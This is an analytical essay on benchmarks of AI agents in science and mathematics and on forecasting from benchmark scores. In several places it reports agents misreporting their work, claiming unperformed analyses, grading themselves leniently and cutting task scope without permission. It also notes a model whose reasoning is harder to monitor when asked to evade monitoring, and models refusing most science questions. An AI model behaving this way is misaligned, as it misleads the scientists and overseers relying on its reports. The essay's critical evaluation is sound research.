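Li and Ho found that models often detect something wrong with the data but treat it as an isolated problem, when it should change the rest of the analysis. In one problem, the agent estimates a gene's effect on the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of the protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discarded four bad calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol found that two fragments responded to the gene differently from the other four, and correctly averaged only those four.

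In another problem, the agents had to determine how a drug affects patients who start treatment at different times. A blood marker influences who gets the drug, and the drug then changes the marker. GPT-5.5 accounted for when treatment started but not for this feedback loop. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded 818 people who were already taking the drug before the study and weighted the remaining patients to correct for the marker's effect on treatment.

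Li and Ho conclude that stronger models improve more at using clues than at spotting them. The evidence for this is weaker than for the scores, because it comes from selected runs and from what the models wrote about their own reasoning. Lex Flagel, who reviewed some of the problems, thought that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data and were not cautious enough about them. Some agents that appear to have failed to use a clue may not have noticed it.

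A scientist can correct an analysis if the agent's notes mention two odd fragments, but not if the agent never detected them. OpenAI argues that even partial automation could be valuable, because an attempt costs several dollars while a human expert would cost thousands. But at a success rate of 28.7%, about seven in ten attempts give a wrong answer, and wrong answers look the same as right ones. The savings depend on how long a scientist takes to tell them apart, which GeneBench-Pro doesn't measure.

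### Broader work in the life sciences

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in the same month as GeneBench-Pro, covers many more kinds of work but grades them less exactly. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks include designing experiments, finding out why an assay failed, judging whether laboratory results justify a clinical trial and explaining findings to others. Just over half come with files, such as gene sequences, microscope images or raw instrument output.

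Models can search the web, but they receive each task once and give one final answer. They can't ask what the scientist meant or find out whether a proposed experiment worked. Liu and colleagues accept that a multi-turn exchange would be closer to real use, but they chose the single answer to isolate performance on each task.

An answer earns points under an expert rubric, which has 25 criteria on average, and passes if it gets at least 70% of the points. In one task, a model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of cervical cancer. It has to sort the measured spots into four groups, identify the cells in each, and recommend one or two targeted treatments. The rubric gives 30 points for interpreting the groups, 21 for possible drug targets and 25 for the treatment recommendations. An answer that did the first two parts perfectly but recommended no treatments would earn 51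 of 76 points (67%) and fail.

The same rubric shows how hard it is to mark open-ended work fairly. The task requires statistics only on the recommended targets, and the rubric favours NECTIN4 and HER3, but 15 points are for three other targets. A model that recommended NECTIN4 and HER3 and followed the request exactly could lose a fifth of the marks, although reviewers were supposed to remove requirements that weren't in the question.

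GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, did best at launch, passing 36.1% of tasks and earning 57.6% of the available points on average. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 25.7%. There were 171 tasks that no model passed on any attempt.

By September, OpenAI was reporting 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra on an edition called "Gold v1". It is unclear from the table whether these are pass rates or average points. Scores have risen by more than 20 points since June if they are pass rates, but have hardly changed if they are average points. The edition is also different, so the September scores can't be assumed to be comparable with the earlier ones.

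### Laboratory evidence and the next experiment

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, which tests whether agents can interpret the kinds of images scientists work with every day. These tend to be less clear than the images scientists choose for publication. A gel, which separates DNA or protein by size, may show neat bands in a paper but smears in daily work. The agent receives pictures of gels and plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images, and instrument readings. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments.

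BioBasicsBench tests skills that GeneBench-Pro's simulated tables don't, such as reading gels. But its agents receive evidence from experiments that someone else has already run, so an agent could read every gel correctly without being able to prepare one or decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is another small test, which examines how agents decide what to do next. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees only the records that existed at the time and has to commit to the next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

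GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With only 20 tasks and one run of each, the margin of error is about seven or eight points. Each agent ran in its own developer's harness, so the scores reflect the harness as well as the model. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 took almost 35.

Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. The pattern in GeneBench-Pro is similar, but the right choice is less certain here. A laboratory may have chosen poorly, in which case an agent that proposed a better experiment would lose marks. A second group of experts, given the same records, might also disagree with the first.

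Real experiments also take time, and a bad choice can waste months. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) simulates a year in four greenhouse compartments. The agent decides which climate settings to try and when, whether to abandon a crop, and which measurements to take while the plants grow. At the end it recommends one set of settings, which *SlowLab* scores in weather the agent has not seen.

Feng tested three low-cost language-model agents on 48 simulated sites. Their recommendations did about as well as a standard grower's setting but clearly worse than Bayesian optimisation, even though that method started from the same standard setting. Bayesian optimisation is an established statistical method that uses earlier results to pick the next trial. The agents ran their experiments in two batches, with all four compartments on the same schedule, so measurements taken during a season never changed what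 they planted.

Feng also used other methods to reanalyze the evidence that the agents had collected. The recommendations didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the agents had started in the wrong place and tried the wrong experiments. These were cheap models in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what the best agents would do. But the simulation tested how well agents choose experiments, which a test on finished data cannot measure.

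### Uneven gains between two models

OpenAI's September table also includes Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents carry out scientific tasks on the command line, and MedChemBench, an internal OpenAI test. The table gives scores for the same two models on all four science tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
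| GeneBench-Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.9 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

A forecaster would see a large gain in scientific ability by following only Terminal-Bench Science, but almost no change by following only LifeSciBench. Some of the gain may come from better use of the computer, since Astra also scored about 21 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI lists as a coding test. Anthropic's models improved by a similar amount on Terminal-Bench Science, from 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, so the gain is not specific to OpenAI's training.

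Work at the command line is part of research, and doing it faster could save scientists time. But the small gains on the other tests are evidence against treating the 42 points as a measure of scientific judgement. Terminal-Bench Science also leaves out physical experiments, where an agent cannot correct a failed step by running another command.

### Whether agents report what they did

A scientist who delegates an analysis receives a result and an account of how the agent reached it. Most of the scores above depend on the result or the written answer, so an agent can score well even if its account is false. Suppose an agent gives our biochemistry laboratory the right estimate but falsely says that it repeated the analysis without the faulty instrument. The laboratory will trust the estimate more than it should, and may publish a paper that reports a check nobody carried out.

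GeneBench-Pro would not detect this, because its grading script ignores the short description of reasoning that the agent has to submit with its numbers. Li and Ho falsely tell the agent that they will also grade the quality of its reasoning and that the data came from a real experiment. A model that recognised these claims as false could behave differently in the test than in a laboratory, though Li and Ho don't report any such case.

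Rubrics can create the opposite problem. LifeSciBench gives points for stating particular reasoning steps, so an agent can earn points by saying that it made a check. The grader needs a record of the agent's commands to know whether that statement is true. To test honesty as well as completion, an evaluator would have to compare every claim in the final report with that record and publish the two scores separately.

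OpenAI reports that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and the tools available to it. However, a model that describes its tools accurately can still misreport an analysis. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. To find out what an agent did, evaluators should therefore rely more on the commands it ran and the files it changed than on its explanations.

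### Benchmarks built by model developers

OpenAI built GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench, ran the models on them and announced that its own models came first. LabCritics describes LifeSciBench as both the most rigorously constructed life-science benchmark so far and a way for OpenAI to measure its own products. The company could favour its models without being dishonest, by testing skills it already cares about or by using a harness that suits its models.

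OpenAI says in its GeneBench-Pro announcement that its researchers used GPT models to find easy problems and make them harder, so they suspected the benchmark would be biased against GPT models. It reports that competing models still did no better than the corresponding GPT model at the time of release, and usually did much worse.

The argument has some merit, because adversarial filtering lowers the score of the model used as the filter. But it can also help that model. When a GPT model misunderstood a draft for reasons unrelated to the science, the designers had a chance to fix the wording. They would have been less likely to find wording that confused only Claude or Gemini. Cyrillus Tan, one of the outside reviewers, observed that small changes in a prompt can greatly affect which analyses seem allowed.

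OpenAI's figures also support its reply less clearly than the wording suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%, above GPT-5.5's 12.0%, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI doesn't specify which GPT model "corresponds" to Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether this result contradicts the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over all the other companies' models is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

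OpenAI's September table has no scores for other companies' models on GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench or MedChemBench. OpenAI says that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refused most of the questions, but gives no reason for the blanks beside Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Refusals are an obstacle for a scientist who wants help, but they show little about what a model could do if it answered. The table does include some results unfavourable to OpenAI, such as Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

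Reilly and colleagues avoid the most direct conflict of interest, since none of the five models on LabBench belongs to their company, Gamow Labs. They still have a stake in the subject, because they invite partners to work with them on it.

A forecaster who follows successive models from one company may worry less about unfair comparisons with rivals, but scores may still rise faster than performance on other biological analyses if the company trains its models on the weaknesses that its own test reveals. OpenAI says that benchmarks like GeneBench-Pro can turn a vague weakness into something it can diagnose and improve. Independent runs by Artificial Analysis can check whether OpenAI tested its rivals fairly, but OpenAI also wrote the 50 problems used in those runs.

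## Tests on problems that nobody had solved

The physicists who built TheoPhysEval ran out of calculations that people could do but the best model could not. Designers of other tests face the same shortage. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that reasoning benchmarks used to follow a standard recipe. They used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that an expert could find in several hours. He gives GPQA as the typical example and considers the recipe obsolete. He thinks a new benchmark has to give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the AI.

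Each of these changes makes a test slower or more expensive to build, though Burnham's own example of a test that goes beyond text took little effort. He and his colleagues laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. For work that is hard to grade, he suggests using institutions that already judge people, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official judges marked AI solutions in 2025.

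Benchmark designers can also use problems that no human has solved. A model can't have memorised the answers, and grading can still be easy if a computer can check proposed solutions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, Epoch's set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, shows how quickly models can work through even very hard questions with known answers. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). That is three of the 48 problems Epoch kept private. Other accounts give about 5%, a difference of less than one problem.

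GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported. Later models raised the record, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI rounds the score to 98% and describes it as saturation.

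Epoch corrected the test between those last two scores. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public.

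The old scores are therefore too low by an unknown amount. At worst, if no correct solution to any of those 19 faulty problems would have earned a point, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the original 50, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be about three-fifths of the achievable score. The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the errors may not have changed the marking. A forecaster who draws one line from 38% to 97.6% will still count some of the increase that came from correcting the problems as progress in AI.

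OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, that part included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. If the access had inflated the score, one would expect the opposite pattern. However, the difference is not statistically significant, and the result is evidence only about GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra.

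### Checking an answer that nobody knows

Some open problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the factors of a very large number can take enormous effort, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Epoch built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems about finding mathematical objects that are similarly easy to check, and wrote a checking program for each problem.

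Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that this method covers little of mathematics because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and a short program cannot test a proof. A checking program can confirm that a proposed object works but cannot establish that none exists. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required form, and in July 2026 it removed two because their programs would not have identified correct solutions reliably enough. A solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

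FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, requires formal proofs. Each task is a conjecture written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the benchmark needs no answer key. The AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture, which means a false conjecture is still a fair task. A separate program then confirms that the submission addresses exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions.

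Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument on this benchmark but fail to translate it into Lean within the budget.

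Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier case, Erdős problem 741, in which the word "density" had several possible meanings. An AI agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remains open. They took 50 of the 68 statements in their own benchmark from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. They used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those.

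### Choosing the problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. Bloom has criticised using the whole collection as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only a small change to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 of the 652 conjectures still open in August 2026, choosing those whose solutions would be good enough for a high-level journal if a human had produced them. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before then.

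Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single new insight could in principle solve all seven and raise the score by ten points, though Bloom would find that surprising.

### How budgets and attempts change the count

In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

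Astra's score depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated the model's spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch therefore discarded any solution that cost more than $300, which removed only the solution to problem 1, at $405. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored 4%.

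That discarded result may be the most notable of them all. Erdős called problem 1 perhaps his first serious problem, and it dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has n members, its largest number N can't fall below some fixed fraction c of 2ⁿ:

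N ≥ c · 2ⁿ

Mathematicians had managed to get N down to about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any positive number ε, however small, there are sets with

N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ

so no fixed fraction works and the conjecture is false. The proof does not show how many members a set needs for a given ε, although Adamczewski and Bloom think that a little more work would supply this.

Epoch ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems.

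| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

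1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If Astra solves a problem one time in three, its chance of solving it at least once is 33% with one attempt, 70% with three and 87% with five. A score from single attempts will therefore miss many problems that a model can sometimes solve. A count over many attempts includes them, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. Astra also failed in all 172 of its attempts on 56 other problems, with two to five attempts on each, but it may be able to solve some of them. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, it would still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time.

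The cost per solution also depends on which attempts are counted. The official run cost about $10,000 per solved problem, assuming every failed attempt stopped at $300. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, though some of that money was spent on solving the same problems again.

Trying a different system can solve more new problems than repeating runs of the same one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the older FrontierMath problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one problem that no other model or run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, probably because it was the only system with web search.

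People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released together that month. The Next Web reports that many of the papers have Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned the others may contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

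The 17 solutions make up a quarter of the list. The gap between that share and Astra's 3% doesn't show that models became eight times better in two months, because Epoch's tally includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of such evidence, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A count of 722 papers likewise doesn't show how many problems a company tried or how much it spent. Even so, a large batch of formally checked proofs is strong evidence that the official run understated what the best systems could do with more resources.

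The solutions will also make the benchmark less useful for testing later models, which may be trained on them. Epoch plans to drop solved problems when it compares such models. Dropping all 17 would leave 51 conjectures, which would presumably be harder on average than the original 68.

### Importance and credit

A solution to an open problem is a new research result, whereas a correct answer on GPQA adds nothing to chemistry because the question writer already knew it. Solving open problems is therefore much more direct evidence that AI can contribute to a field, but it is weaker evidence that the field is moving faster. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" Astra's five solutions, and that their effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the ideas in them.

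Those ideas may or may not be new. A small, overlooked change to an existing method can solve a famous problem, and experts need time to tell such a solution apart from a real advance. Even counting the arguments is difficult. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, while its two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

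The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system can choose good questions, since all 68 conjectures are questions that Erdős and others already considered worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it.

Credit is hard to assign when a person works with an AI system and publishes only the result. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Tao has complained that the prompts behind such announcements usually remain private, so nobody else can judge how much the person steered the search. Epoch's runs are clearer on this point because the model works without human help.

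Earlier mathematicians may also deserve some of the credit. Two researchers used ChatGPT to search the literature for solutions to the Erdős problems on Bloom's website and found forgotten solutions to at least nine. An AI system that "solves" such a problem may only be repeating a proof from its training data. Credit also matters to the people who work on these problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician van Doorn hurried to finish his own Erdős projects without AI in late 2025 because he wanted the results to be his.

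### Research reports on open scientific questions

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. The Scientific Challenge Atlas, a planned list of open problems that the University of Michigan is developing with OpenAI and others, leaves out any problem without a plausible way to verify the answer, according to the university's *A proposed public registry*. That keeps the grading reliable but excludes much of science.

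In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to grade such work by asking scientists to define success in advance. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. All the experiments run on a computer. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

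An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the research direction and the full list of conditions. It must return a new paper, the code and its experiment logs. Lee and colleagues gave nine agents internet access, powerful computers and no time limit, and relaunched them up to five times if they stopped early. Each agent wrote 15 reports, 135 in total.

GPT-6 Astra judged every report four times on three conditions. A report passed on integrity if its claims matched the code and logs, on completeness if it came with everything the task required, and on sufficiency if it met the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. A report had to satisfy every item under a condition to pass it. The last column of the table uses a looser pass mark.

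| Agent | Reports | Passed on integrity | Complete | Met the scientist's standard | Met at least 90% of that standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five other agents | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inc. Russia correctly reports that Astra produced one complete paper, but "complete" here means only that the paper contained everything the task required. The paper also met the integrity condition but fell short of the scientist's standard. No report satisfied all three conditions.

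Some of the 114 integrity failures were not fabrications. The most common fault, in 90 reports, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, some of the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. A report failed if it had one fault of any size, so Astra failed on four of its 15 reports despite passing about 98% of the individual integrity items.

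The completeness result is less informative about scientific ability. Of the 135 reports, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, but a journal might well publish a paper without these. The scientific shortfalls are more serious: 83 reports missed the scientist's targets, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

Lee and colleagues report no human attempts, so nobody knows how well human scientists would do under the same rules. Some conditions require a particular outcome, such as a method that reconstructs functions faster than two existing ones. If no such method exists, even an excellent and honest paper would fail.

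The judging is also open to doubt. Astra marked its own reports, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the marking lists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. According to Inc. Russia, scientists always agreed with the judge about the direction of the research, but agreed about its scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later paper on how AI agents misreport their results, notes that such integrity verdicts come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and that no known study has checked them claim by claim against blinded human verdicts.

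Under strict marking, small errors by the judge can fail many good reports. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each item on a 50-item list, about 40% of flawless reports would fail. If the judge favoured its own work, that could explain part of Astra's lead over the other agents, but not why all of Astra's reports missed the scientists' standard.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty list, so the check counted 41 out of 41 runs as finished. In 34 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had not met but wrote up the shortfall when it could have tried another approach. In 21, it reduced the scope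 of the task without permission.

Longer working times were not associated with better reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Sol met far more of the scientists' conditions. No agent did better on the tasks where it worked longer. On the Erdős problems, however, some of Astra's solutions needed more than the standard budget. These findings are compatible because a Lean checker rejects failed proofs, so the agent has to keep trying, while an agent writing a report can decide for itself that the work is finished.

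## Extrapolating benchmark scores to a date

To predict when AI systems will master a test, forecasters usually fit a curve to the best scores so far and extend it into the future. The predicted date depends heavily on which curve they choose. If the best score rises from 20% to 40% in a year, a straight line reaches 100% three years later and an impossible 120% the year after that.

### Why forecasters use S-curves

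Because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, forecasters usually fit an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This shape also makes sense when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose our biochemistry laboratory's 100 questions include a few easy ones, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A steadily improving model gains few points while it can answer only the easy questions, many as it starts to answer the medium ones, and few again when only the hardest remain.

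The most common S-curve is the logistic curve. It turns into a straight line if the forecaster replaces each score p with its log-odds:

L = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a score of 80% means odds of four to one. L is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. At 10% and 1% it has the same values with a minus sign. The forecaster then assumes that L rises by a fixed amount k each month:

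L(t) = L(0) + k·t

On this curve, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, and slightly longer to rise from 90% to 99%.

Very low scores strongly influence the forecast. Going from 1% to 5% takes only four more correct answers on a 100-question test, but in log-odds it is as large a gain as going from 50% to 84%. A few lucky answers by an early model can therefore move the predicted date by months.

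### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, applies this method to several sciences. It examines what AI could do by 2030 if developers keep increasing computing power at the recent rate. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch expects it to be about 1,000 times higher by 2030. Epoch argues that once models begin to make progress on a task, more computing power usually brings predictable further gains. Across different models, however, training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores.

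The fitted curves themselves use only scores and dates. For each benchmark, Epoch collected results from leaderboards and model announcements, and kept those that were plausibly the best at the time. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If s is the original score and c is the score from guessing, the rescaled score is

p = (s − c)/(1 − c)

Epoch first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test such as GPQA, so GPT-4's 39% becomes about 19%. Epoch then fitted an S-curve to the record scores and drew a band around it where 90% of new results should fall, assuming that results are normally distributed around the curve. Epoch acknowledges that the real uncertainty is larger, because the band reflects only the recent trend.

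Using only record scores can overstate progress, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one and more companies now compete on each benchmark. If every score has an independent random error of about four points, the best score from two equally able models will be about two points too high on average, and the best from ten about six. Going from two models to ten would therefore raise the record by about four points on average, even if the models did not improve.

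The table shows when Epoch expected models to solve some of its benchmarks.

| Field | Benchmark | Tasks | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 2026 |
| Software | RE-Bench | AI research engineering that takes people about eight hours | 2027 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath | Questions up to expert level with easily checked answers | As early as 2027 |
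| Molecular biology | PoseBusters | Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | In the next few years |
| Molecular biology | ProtocolQA | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | By 2030, with large uncertainty |

Epoch concluded from these trends that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. Epoch treats this as a minimum because the method covers only tasks where scores are already rising. The method leaves out work that no benchmark fully covered, such as proposing a biological hypothesis and identifying the experiments to test it.

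### How the projections have held up

AI has improved at mathematics faster than Epoch's curve predicted. Epoch projected that FrontierMath would be solved in 2027 at the earliest, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier. Part of the rise came from Epoch correcting faulty questions, though the corrected score is still near the maximum.

Extrapolation did worse on tasks with no trend to extend. In 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which models had not yet improved much. Epoch considered success before 2030 plausible but gave no date. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and Astra solved five more Erdős problems. BixBench, which tests complete analyses of biological data, also showed no clear progress in 2025, but frontier models had mostly saturated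 it by mid-2026.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as projected, but the result is hard to interpret. The best score was about 70% when Epoch published its report, and scores have since approached 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed, which The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

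About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If their tests rejected every independently written solution, a model working independently could score at most 84%. The actual limit is probably higher, since a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions. Even so, scores near 100% suggest that models have either learned the expected solutions or become good at guessing what the tests require.

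Epoch considered the risk that developers tune their models to a benchmark, but argued that this matters less for long-term trends than for comparing models at one moment, because older benchmarks had the same problem and their scores still rose along with real ability. This argument is reasonable if the distortion stays about the same over time, but on a public test the distortion can grow, because each new model is trained on more copies of the questions and solutions.

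The forecast dates for molecular biology have not arrived yet, and the best new evidence comes from different tasks. Epoch described two separate routes for AI in biology: specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and general assistants that read papers and suggest fixes for experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) makes the two harder to separate. It reports that the company's general models designed new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that the latest ones did about as well as specialised models, or better, on most computational tests. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures.

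OpenAI also had proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs tested in a laboratory, where they showed signs of attaching to five targets. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the results don't show what the general model could do alone.

### The 10–20% productivity estimate

Solving a benchmark does not show how much time AI will save a scientist, so Epoch AI based its productivity estimate on studies of programmers. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch's summary of its report, predicts that AI assistants will eventually make researchers 10–20% more productive within the tasks the assistants help with. The full report bases this range on field trials in which software engineers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from late 2023.

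Epoch argues by analogy with programming. Coding assistants made programmers more productive, and scores in mathematics and biology are now rising as coding scores did. Epoch therefore expects mathematicians and theoretical biologists to get comparable assistants, and to benefit at least as much as programmers did from early coding assistants. Mathematics and theoretical biology may be harder to automate than programming, but Epoch expects several more years of AI progress to make up for that.

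Epoch cites a review of seven programming studies. Six found that AI increased speed or output by 20–70%. The seventh, which Epoch says may have used the most thorough method, found a slowdown of about 20%. Epoch takes a 20% improvement as its starting point for current tools but acknowledges considerable uncertainty.

This calculation doesn't use any of the fitted curves, so the estimate from the Copilot trials would be the same if SWE-bench Verified had stayed at 70%. The benchmarks support only the claim that other fields will get useful assistants.

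Epoch's full report calls its 10–20% estimate a likely minimum for 2030 and says the effect could be larger because AI has improved a lot since the Copilot trials. The summary instead says the gain would come "eventually". A forecaster who quotes the figure should say whether it is a lower limit or a best guess, and which year it applies to.

The range applies only to work outside the laboratory. If a biochemist spends half the week in the laboratory and half on reading, analysis and writing, a 10–20% gain in those three tasks frees about 5–8% of the week.

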